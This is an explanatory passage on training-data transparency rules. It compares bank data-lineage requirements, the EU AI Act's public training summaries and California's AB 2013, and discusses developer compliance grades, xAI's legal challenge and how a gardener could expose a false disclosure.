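Text searches and influence scores need the company's complete training set, and the gardener cannot make the company hand it over. The European Union and California now require developers to publish or keep some record of this data. Bank supervisors introduced a comparable requirement more than ten years ago, and even large, wealthy banks have struggled to meet it.

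### A precedent in banking

Suppose a supervisor asks a bank how much it would lose if a certain hedge fund failed. One subsidiary may have lent the fund money and another may have traded with it, each using its own software and its own name for the fund. To give a reliable total, staff have to find every relevant record and know what it means.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 revealed that banks' computer systems could not collect and report data on risk well enough. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, responded in January 2013 with principles for doing so, known as BCBS 239. To follow them, a bank needs lineage records that connect each figure in a risk report to the systems it came from.

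The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives supervisors' ratings of 31 of the world's most important banks, based on data from June 2022. Only two fully complied with every principle, up from none in the previous assessment. The committee had expected all of them to comply about six years earlier. Most banks were rated "largely compliant" or better, meaning they needed at most minor changes.

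Many banks still had old, fragmented computer systems and did some of the work by hand. Several lacked complete data lineage or a common set of terms. Their improvement programmes were often underfunded, and boards and senior managers gave them too little attention. Some banks had also extended their plans to more subsidiaries and kinds of report, which delayed completion.

Average ratings for a few principles fell between 2019 and 2022. This may be partly because supervisors in some countries had begun inspecting banks more closely and found problems they had missed before.

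Bank supervisors can see a bank's records in confidence and visit its offices, which gives them better access than most people who want to know about training data. The Basel Committee still urged them to use stronger penalties, such as fines and limits on payments to shareholders. It also recommended "fire drills", which test a bank's reporting under stress. A regulator could run a similar drill for training data by naming a web page and giving the company a week to find every copy.

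### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest rules on data apply to high-risk systems, including some used in health care and criminal justice. Three articles cover record-keeping.

| Article | What the developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Manage how it collects, labels and cleans data, and consider where the data came from | The standards for quality are loosely worded |
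| 11, technical documentation | Describe the system before selling it, including the provenance of its training data and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it | The public does not see most of it |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it automatically logs events | The logs cover the system in use, not the preparation of its training data |

The EU AI Act's annex on technical documentation uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data. Article 10 requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and free of errors "to the best extent possible". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this wording makes the requirement hard to apply, and that checking whether data is representative requires a large random sample or the whole dataset, not just a description. The Act allows for such checks by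 letting national authorities examine a high-risk system's training data as well as its documentation.

However, these rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many countries were not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had given the European Commission a point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

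### The public summary of training content

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty also applies to open-source models. It took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

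The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training and requires different amounts of detail for different sources.

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used, with a link if there is one | The names of smaller ones |
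| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | Who the rights holders are, and which works it licensed |
| Other private datasets | Names, if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description | The names of the rest |
| Pages it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and every individual page |
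| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services | How much it used |
| Text or images from other AI models | The names of those models, if they are on the market | The amount and the exact contents |

Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. All developers must also describe how they respected requests not to use content and how they removed illegal material.

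Companies do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They report total size by choosing one of three ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. A company that tripled its text from 3 trillion tokens to 9 trillion would report the same range. The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures, and it complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission adopted the think tank's categories but "watered down" the detail.

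The gardener's small site would probably not be in the top 10% of domains. For domains that are not on the list, the European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular site. The answer could mislead the gardener. The deduplication program discarded the gardener's own copy, so the company could truthfully say that it had not trained on anything from the gardener's site.

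A company can also avoid listing domains by using someone else's crawl. If it downloads a collection from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, it only has to name the collection as a public dataset and link to it. The encyclopedia articles behind the scoring program might not appear in the summary, because the section on removing content excludes methods for selecting good data.

### What developers published

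In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content on developers' websites, in model repositories and through search engines (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four, along with a Microsoft document that resembled the template for these summaries. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

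These companies had little to fear at the time because the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, suggests that they were taking advantage of this delay. OpenAI and Google told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and Mistral published short descriptions of their data but did not follow the template.

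Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Developers most likely published more because fines were approaching, but they had also had more time to prepare.

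The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, grades summaries with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. An evaluator answers up to 242 questions about each document and scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight for important questions. A second person checks the scores. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade covers how easily people can find and understand the information.

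| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Of the 64 summaries graded by December, 27 got a D+ or lower for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got the lowest grades. Microsoft answered a question about whether the model was trained on public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

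In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, even though the template has a field for them. Most developers said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but did not give the version. Common Crawl publishes new collections periodically, so readers need the version to look up which pages it contained. Some companies were also noncommittal. Microsoft, for example, said it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

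The grades measure how well a document follows the template, and the evaluators could not check the document against the training data. The grades also favour developers with little to report. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the image company Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details.

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the office is investigating whether developers have complied with the summary requirement.

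The EU body that enforces the AI Act has limited resources. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if they are available to Californians and came out in 2022 or later. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists the topics it has to cover:

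- **Origin.** The sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, and when it first used the datasets.
- **Content.** The number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for datasets that keep changing, and how the data serves the system's purpose.
- **Rights.** Whether the data includes copyrighted material or is in the public domain, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.
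- **People.** Whether it includes personal information or aggregate information about consumers.
- **Processing.** How the developer cleaned or changed the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems used only for cybersecurity or flying aircraft, and those built for national security and available only to federal bodies. It sets no standard form for the summary of training data. Shen and colleagues trace how the bill lost detail in the legislature. An early version required "a description" of the data, but lawmakers changed this to a high-level summary after critics raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility. Lobbying also led to more exemptions and let developers report ranges instead of exact figures.

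OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a document about their training data. OpenAI's is short and lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, a description that would fit almost any large language model. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services. In it, Google acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". A rights holder cannot tell which of the two applies to a particular work. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. Shen and colleagues still think none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

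No particular agency is responsible for enforcing AB 2013. The state's attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 600,000 violations would equal the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. A company that fears a copyright case may therefore prefer to risk the penalty rather than disclose its sources. Failing to disclose could cost a company much more in the EU, where the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

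### Trade secrets and costs

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes its claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection. Developers spend heavily on finding good data, and a rival who knew exactly which sources they had chosen could copy the result without paying for the search.

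On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without identifying anything unusual about its own data or cleaning methods. The day after suing, xAI had published a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require disclosing more.

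The claim about forced speech did better. The judge decided that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because people can use the information to choose between products. Commercial speech receives less protection than other speech, but the judge still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, since the state had not yet shown that the law went no further than necessary.

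xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In July 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the state, as Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) recounts. It argued that governments should have considerable freedom to require accurate information about commercial products.

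Trade secrecy justifies withholding some facts better than others. The exact mixture of sources and the filter settings could help a competitor, and the EU template lets companies withhold both. Telling the gardener whether the pruning text is in the training set would reveal very little. Shen and colleagues call this kind of answer "membership access" and say that no current policy requires it. They warn that providing it would be costly and could expose a company's methods. Someone who asked about millions of pages could reconstruct much of a dataset, but the company could reduce that risk by answering only people who can show that they wrote the text.

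A developer could give the full record of its training data to a regulator in confidence, as banks do with their records. Shen and colleagues mention another option, in which a developer commits to a dataset before training, for example with a hash, and later proves mathematically that it used only that data. This would let outsiders check for undisclosed additions without seeing the contents, but the proofs need more research before they are practical for large models.

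xAI also objected to the cost. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its complaint of "substantial compliance costs" that it could never recover from the state. The cost of reconstructing old records can be high, as the ecologists at Coweeta found. The EU template allows for this by letting developers of older models explain which information they could not recover with reasonable effort.

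The argument is less convincing for new models. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative produced much better summaries than companies with far more money, which suggests that lack of money was not the main obstacle, although they may have had simpler data and less reason to worry about lawsuits.

### Voluntary disclosure and disclosure in court

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, offers some evidence of what developers disclose without much legal pressure. It scores developers on 100 indicators. In the first edition, in 2023, ten of these were about data, including its size, sources and processing, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, though the last two editions are not fully comparable because the researchers changed some indicators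 and added companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

Shen and colleagues, several of whom have worked on the index, acknowledge that it is useful for comparing companies but does not make clear how a better score on each indicator would protect copyright or privacy.

Lawsuits can produce more specific information, because US courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents. In the case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup wrote in a June 2025 order that the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections. Anthropic had not published a list of these sources. By contrast, the AI Accountability Lab found in August 2026 that none of the EU summaries mentioned any of the sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

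Courts can also let the opposing party inspect the training data itself, as a US court did in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors. Searches for exact phrases miss reworded text, and Shen and colleagues warn that a company could therefore comply with a rule based on exact matches while training on paraphrases or translations.

### Finding a false statement

Required disclosures can be inaccurate when nobody checks them, as food labels show. Shen and colleagues report that US regulators took random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products had incorrect labels for vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Training data is harder to test than food, because even someone with full use of a model usually cannot tell from its answers what it was trained on.

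| Rule | Who receives the record | Who can compare it with the data | What can follow if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCBS 239 | Bank managers and supervisors | Supervisors | Higher capital requirements, limits on payments to shareholders, or fines |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, on request | The same authorities | Fines, once the rules apply |
| AI Act, public summary | Everyone | The AI Office can demand documents, but does not check individual works | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or removal from the market |
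| AB 2013 | Everyone | Nobody has this duty | Up to $2,500 per violation, or a court order |
| Copyright lawsuit | The court and the other side | The other side's experts, if the court allows it | Penalties from the court, and a weaker case |

Suppose the company that crawled the gardener's page publishes a summary claiming that it used no crawlers and only licensed text. The gardener's web server record of the crawler's visit on 3 March would contradict the claim about crawlers.

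In the EU, the gardener could send this record to the AI Office through its complaint channel. The office could then demand documents from the company and fine it if the summary was false. But the office would not determine whether the pruning text was in the training data, because the European Commission has ruled out checking particular works. The gardener also has no explicit right under the AI Act to sue the company.

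In California, the gardener could ask the attorney general to act. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the gardener would have to show that the false summary caused a financial loss. A loss caused by the copying would not count. Even a successful claim could lead only to a court order or the return of money. Copyright law would give the gardener a stronger reason to sue, and in a copyright case a judge could let an expert search the training data for a sentence from the pruning page.
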